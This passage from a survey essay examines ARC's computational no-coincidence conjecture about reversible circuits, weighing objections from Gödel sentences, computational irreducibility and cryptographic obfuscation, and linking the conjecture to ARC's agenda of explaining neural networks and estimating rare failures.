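Neyman guessed that some polynomial-time verifier has an error rate that is exponentially small in n. If so, the exponential dependence on 1/ε that he mentioned as a possibility in his other guess about the error rate would be unnecessary. Suppose the verifier's error rate is 2^(−n). It then meets any target ε for all n of at least log₂(1/ε). For smaller n, one can try all the relevant inputs, of which there are fewer than 1/ε². For ε = 0.0001, this means using the verifier from n = 14 onwards and trying at most about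 67 million inputs below that. The total running time therefore grows no faster than a power of 1/ε.

Hilton found the amplified version of the conjecture plausible if the computational resources allowed are exponential in 1/ε. He said that proving it from the original conjecture alone would not make him much less confident in the no-coincidence principle, and that it would be useful to know how the resources needed depend on ε. But De Bona's proof also assumes Reduction-Regularity, and Hilton did not see why that should be true.

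## Is the conjecture likely to be true, and what would change if it were false?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture. The main argument for it is that a large circuit without special structure would essentially never have P, so a circuit with P presumably has some structure that explains why. But this does not show that the structure fits into a short advice string or that V can check it in polynomial time.

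### Past coincidences and small circuits

Mathematicians have usually found reasons for apparently outrageous coincidences, which is some evidence that such reasons always exist. Matolcsi recalls that ARC looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a heuristic explanation that seemed about as simple as the statement itself.

The most worrying exception Matolcsi mentions is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. If one treats the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of size 100 is about 2^−8,000, yet an algebraic recipe produces them. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect that they exist for every multiple of 4, but ARC could not find a simple argument for this. Matolcsi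 concluded that ARC was committed to believing that the Hadamard conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed, which he called awkward for the foundation of a research agenda.

ARC also has a little experimental evidence. A reader asked why a circuit drawn uniformly at random from all the reversible circuits of depth n that have P should have a short explanation. Neyman replied that ARC had tried this with small circuits, and that the structure responsible for P was "immediately evident" from looking at them. He did not say how large the circuits were, how many ARC had examined or how it had found them. He added that the experiments leave open what happens as circuits get large.

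A rough calculation suggests that ARC was bound to see obvious structure. The table compares the chance of P under the random-permutation model with the chance that a circuit has P because of a single bit that V can follow from start to finish:

| n | P by luck | P from one bit, n layers | P from one bit, n² layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^−3 | 2 × 10^−3 | 2 × 10^−5 |
| 3 | 1 × 10^−4 | 3 × 10^−4 | 1 × 10^−10 |
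| 4 | 4 × 10^−8 | 4 × 10^−5 | 6 × 10^−18 |
| 5 | 4 × 10^−15 | 4 × 10^−6 | 2 × 10^−27 |
| 7 | 9 × 10^−57 | 4 × 10^−8 | 6 × 10^−53 |

With n layers, as in the reader's question, circuits with this one simple structure are already about a thousand times more common at n = 4 than circuits that have P by luck. So almost any circuit with P that ARC found with n ≥ 4 would have had a visible reason for it. With n² layers, as in ARC's example distribution, circuits that have P by luck would be more common up to n = 6.

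The experiments therefore support the claim that a typical circuit with P has an obvious explanation. Completeness is much more demanding, because it covers every circuit with P, including types so rare that random sampling would never produce one. If some circuits with P have a structure too complicated for any short advice, they are probably among these rare types.

### Truths that hold for no short reason

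One of ARC's readers thought the general no-coincidence principle was almost certainly false. Some mathematical patterns hold for a very long time before they break, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. He argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if these two things never occurred together.

His example of a pattern that breaks was Skewes's number, which concerns a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. The estimate is too high for every x that anyone has checked directly, but Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low, and the first such x is probably near 10^316. This pattern does have a reason, though, which is the same as the reason for Chebyshev's bias. The estimate in effect counts the square of each prime as half a prime, so it is too high until other fluctuations outweigh the excess. The example therefore fits Gowers's principle quite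 well.

The example of long proofs comes from Gödel's speed-up theorem. It is the sentence "this sentence has no proof in ZFC with fewer than 10^100 symbols", where ZFC is the standard system of axioms for mathematics. If the sentence had a proof that short, checking the proof would show that the sentence is false, so ZFC would be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true if ZFC is consistent. ZFC can also prove it, by checking that no string of fewer than 10^100 symbols is a proof of it, but every proof has at least 10^100 symbols.

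Hilton answered that a reason need not be a proof. The Gödel sentence illustrates this, since the argument that it is true takes only a few lines. He also cited the mathematician John Conway's term "probvious", for a statement that a probabilistic argument makes convincing even though it may have no proof. One of Conway's examples is a rule that multiplies even numbers by 3/2 and odd numbers by 3/4, rounding to the nearest whole number. Starting from 8, it gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. If even and odd numbers are about equally common in the sequence, it grows by an average of 6 per cent per step, which is a convincing reason, though not a proof, to think it never returns to 8.

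The reader was not persuaded. He replied that any system for judging heuristic arguments would have Gödel sentences of its own. He also appealed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that the quickest way to find out what a simple system does is often to run it. On this view, most true statements have no explanation beyond "we checked it and it's true", and mathematicians get a misleading impression because the statements they study are unusually well-behaved.

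Much of this is compatible with ARC's view. Suppose somebody picks an arbitrary 15,000-bit program and it is still running after 15,000 steps. This may have no explanation, but it doesn't need one, because a vast number of the 2^15,000 possible programs will run for that long. Hilton's test applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely to occur even once among all the cases one could have picked. P passes this test for large circuits, and one can check this by counting, without relying on mathematical taste.

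Gödel's argument is also harder to use against V than it first appears. ARC's construction with a built-in formula can include a search in which a hit encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, all these circuits have P, but ZFC cannot prove this for all of them at once. V can still accept them without determining whether ZFC is consistent, because no gate changes the wires that carry the proposed proof.

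A more direct attack would use a circuit that has P exactly when V rejects it for every advice string. V would then either accept the circuit wrongly or violate completeness by rejecting it. But the circuit would need to contain a check of V's whole computation on itself. V takes more steps to read the circuit than the circuit has gates, so the check does not fit in a straightforward construction.

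None of this rules out a circuit with P that has no short explanation. ARC's calculation shows only that circuits with P are special in some way, and the structure that makes them special may not be simple. The irreducibility objection therefore remains a reason to doubt the conjecture.

### Hidden reasons and obfuscation

Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC in 2024 and left thinking that its plan to combine logic with statistical reasoning made little sense. A conversation with Aaronson in early 2025 changed his mind. He now thinks the no-coincidence principle identifies an interesting class of questions, but he still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of it to fail for reasons of logic or cryptography.

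His logical worry resembles the reader's. If a circuit checks cases of a true but unprovable statement, its behaviour has a reason that nobody can fully establish. For any single circuit, though, the only obstacle is the length of the proof, since one can always prove P by trying all 2^(2n) relevant inputs.

His cryptographic worry is that a circuit may behave as it does for a reason that nobody can feasibly find without a secret key. He gives the example of circuits built with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

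Encrypting the reason a circuit has P doesn't prevent V from verifying it, because the advice only has to exist, so it can include the key. More generally, suppose an efficient recipe turns random seeds into circuits with P and hides the reason perfectly. V can have the recipe built in and take the seed as advice. It runs the recipe on the seed and accepts if the result is the circuit in question. Since the recipe produces only circuits with P, V never accepts a circuit without it. So no single recipe of this kind can refute the conjecture, however good the encryption.

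The same reply applies to much of what Winer says about obfuscation in his 2026 account of ARC's research. He notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It would rewrite programs so that, if two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. The advice for an obfuscated circuit can be the original circuit and the random bits used to obfuscate it, although soundness can then be hard to prove, as it is for scrambled circuits.

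A stronger form of cryptography could still threaten the conjecture. It would require circuits that have P but look random even to an observer given the most helpful possible hint. Ordinary cryptographic assumptions concern observers who have to find the secret themselves, so they do not imply that such circuits exist.

The objection is much more serious for ARC's practical aims. An explanation of a neural network is useless to someone who can't find it, and Winer accepts that standard analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated the network's weights. ARC proposes to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. Arguments from cryptography suggest that one can't always recover all this information from the finished network, but Winer thinks one can probably extract it from the training process.

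### What theorists think

Neyman says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. He did his doctorate in Columbia University's theory group and has discussed the conjecture with a few professors. He does not report the skeptics' reasons, and nobody seems to have surveyed the field.

De Bona is also inclined to think the conjecture is false. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, he suggests that his result should lower confidence in it somewhat, because a conjecture is harder to believe if it implies a much stronger version of itself. The implication depends on Reduction-Regularity, so someone who doubts that assumption can believe the original conjecture without believing the amplified one.

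Matolcsi finds the no-coincidence principle for mathematical statements dubious, but at least somewhat plausible. He gives ARC's overall plan for AI almost no chance of working, and he says ARC's researchers usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent. The plan could fail in many ways even if the conjecture is true, so these figures are not estimates of the conjecture's probability.

### What can be proved

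Refuting the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ coNP and hence that P ≠ NP, which are both major open problems. De Bona concludes that the conjecture should be very hard to refute even if it is false. Decades of failed attempts would therefore be little evidence that it is true. A more realistic goal would be to refute it conditionally, using an assumption stronger than NP ≠ coNP, but nobody appears to have published such a refutation.

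The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the ZFC axioms. A proof would have to rule out that some large circuit has P by chance, and ARC expects that nobody can do this, however implausible such a circuit is. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works.

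Evidence about a specific verifier would be easier to interpret than evidence about the whole conjecture. Suppose a verifier V has explicit limits on its running time and advice. If V fails, a finite calculation can show this by finding either a circuit with property P that V rejects whatever permitted advice it gets, or a size at which V can accept too many random circuits. ZFC can prove the result of any such calculation. So if ZFC could neither prove nor disprove that V works, V would have to work. This reasoning does not extend to the conjecture, which says only that some verifier works. Refuting it would require showing that every one of infinitely many candidates fails.

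Another reader sketched an argument that nobody could ever prove a counterexample. A counterexample, he reasoned, would have to be an infinite family of circuits with P whose shortest working advice grows faster than any polynomial. Proving it would require a proof that every circuit in the family has P. But that proof would have a fixed length, so with minor changes it could serve as the advice for every circuit in the family.

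Neyman replied that this works only against constructive proofs. Somebody might show that every V misses some circuit with P, without identifying the circuit.

The reader's argument does show that if a family has a proof of P and an efficient program that prints its members, adding both to V makes it accept the whole family. But V needs the program as well as the proof. A proof about "the first circuit on 3n wires that has P and that V rejects" would not help as advice, because V has no efficient way to check that a given circuit fits this description.

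Even a constructive refutation may be possible, because it could provide a method that produces a different family of circuits to defeat each verifier V, rather than one family that defeats them all. If V is extended to handle that family, the method produces another family that defeats the extended verifier, V′. For this to continue indefinitely, the circuits would have to become harder to construct as the verifiers became slower, so that no verifier had time to run the method against itself.

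### What ARC rests on the conjecture

ARC's interest in the conjecture comes from a surprising fact about trained neural networks. Their loss, which measures their errors on the training data, is far lower than that of a network with random weights. ARC wants to explain this fully in terms of the network's internal structure. It believes such an explanation exists because it believes all surprising mathematical structure has one. Researchers disagree about this intuition, and ARC formulated the conjecture partly to turn the disagreement into a precise question.

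The Alignment Research Center says its belief in the conjecture is "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in its overall agenda. If the conjecture were false, the center says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

Dunbar and Aaronson draw similar conclusions. They write that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviours create detectable structure, which would make it feasible to interpret AI models. If it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and one should expect to find them inside AI models.

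The second inference seems too strong. A refutation would show that every otherwise suitable verifier misses some circuits with P. These could be extremely rare, even among circuits with P, and training might never produce anything like them. A refutation would be much more worrying if ordinary search or training could find the missed circuits.

ARC accepts that the conjecture may turn out to be trivially true or trivially false, and considers the first more likely. For example, a fast way to find hits would make it true without explaining anything. Completeness allows no exceptions, so a single strange family of circuits for each verifier would make the conjecture false, even if nearly all circuits with P had good explanations. In that case, ARC could reasonably weaken the completeness requirement instead of giving up its agenda.

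There is also a gap between the conjecture and the fact about neural networks that ARC wants to explain. One reader suggested that ARC show that the conjecture implies the result it needs, and sketched a version in which the outrageous property is that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, predicts text well on average. But one can usually tell whether a network has this property by testing it on a few random inputs, whereas even a circuit without P will almost always pass such a test.

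Dunbar and Aaronson took a step towards closing the gap by working out which random networks behave like random functions. Each layer of their networks takes randomly weighted sums and applies a fixed activation function to each one. They tracked how the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs changes from layer to layer.

ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with 0. With ReLU, two uncorrelated responses have a correlation of about 0.32 after one more layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The correlation approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, so very deep ReLU networks respond to all inputs in almost the same way, much as deep random circuits with ordinary gates become constant.

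If the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs, the correlation instead shrinks exponentially with depth. Tanh, an S-shaped function, meets these conditions, and so does ReLU if one subtracts about 0.4 from its output. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation shrinks this way for very wide networks, using an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width.

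Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge that reversible circuits still have an advantage over neural networks. The outputs of polynomial-size reversible circuits can be independent up to an exponentially small error, while the result for neural networks guarantees only a polynomially small one. A polynomially small error is too large for the kind of argument from pairs of inputs that shows P to be rare. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version of the conjecture is true.

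### ARC's work since 2025

When ARC published the conjecture in February 2025, it had not worked on it directly for some time. That year it reorganised its research around the matching sampling principle, under which explanations should let an algorithm do at least as well as random sampling. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account from December 2025, calls the resulting research problems "astonishingly concrete" and recounts days spent at a whiteboard arguing about combinatorics.

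The practical motive is estimating the probability of very rare failures. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10^18 trials, but someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million trials in total.

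The argument for the new principle still relies on the idea that there are no outrageous coincidences. Suppose a simple heuristic estimate is that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. An algorithm that is not allowed to generalise from samples can detect it only if there is a reason for it, and ARC argues that there must be one, because a gap of this size would not arise by chance among 2^100 inputs. For example, the output might depend on only ten of the input bits. The advice can then identify those bits, and the algorithm can try all 1,024 settings of them.

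Refuting the conjecture would nevertheless not by itself refute the matching sampling principle. For a circuit with P, the advice could be that there are no hits. The estimator does not have to verify the advice, so it could correctly answer zero to every question about how often hits occur. ARC explicitly accepts unverifiable advice in some cases. For instance, if a training process tried many random networks and kept one with an unusually high average output, the explanation could just be that the network was selected this way.

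ARC's early successes with the new principle also provide little evidence about the conjecture. By late 2025, ARC had an algorithm for estimating the size of the region where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap, and believed it had one for random neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Both kinds of object are random, so they have no special structure and the advice is empty. ARC had made only partial progress on networks with a trained layer, where advice matters.

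In June 2026 Winer restated the no-coincidence principle, which he described as one of the oldest parts of ARC's agenda. He explained that ARC claims only that when a heuristic argument fails, a more sophisticated argument can account for the failure, not that every heuristic argument is right.

ARC's best guess in 2026 was that advice should describe structure through some form of compression. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce the network, but it would be slow because it would have to repeat the training. The advice might therefore consist of this program and a series of longer, faster ones. V's rule for short programs applies the same idea to circuits with P. Winer calls many of these ideas "half-baked"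 and attributes this to the lack of a non-trivial example that ARC fully understands.

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano described ARC's planned family of estimators in more detail. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single explanation of about the same size that the estimators can use for typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question.

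This plan commits ARC to a stronger claim than it made in 2025, when its researchers thought they might have to accept some facts about a computation without explanation, such as a chess queen being worth about nine pawns. Matolcsi objected that one could then also accept "the model behaves nicely" without explanation, which would defeat the purpose. Christiano says that ARC has abandoned this idea and now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, given a particular chess program and opponent, an estimator should be able to predict how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning more accurately than playing out a similar number of games would.

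The only unexplained facts would be those that come from the outside world, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in text. Christiano considers the new claims bolder and easier to falsify. If ARC fails to explain networks that work in a fully specified environment, such as a Python interpreter, it can no longer attribute the failure to facts about the world that have no explanation inside the network.
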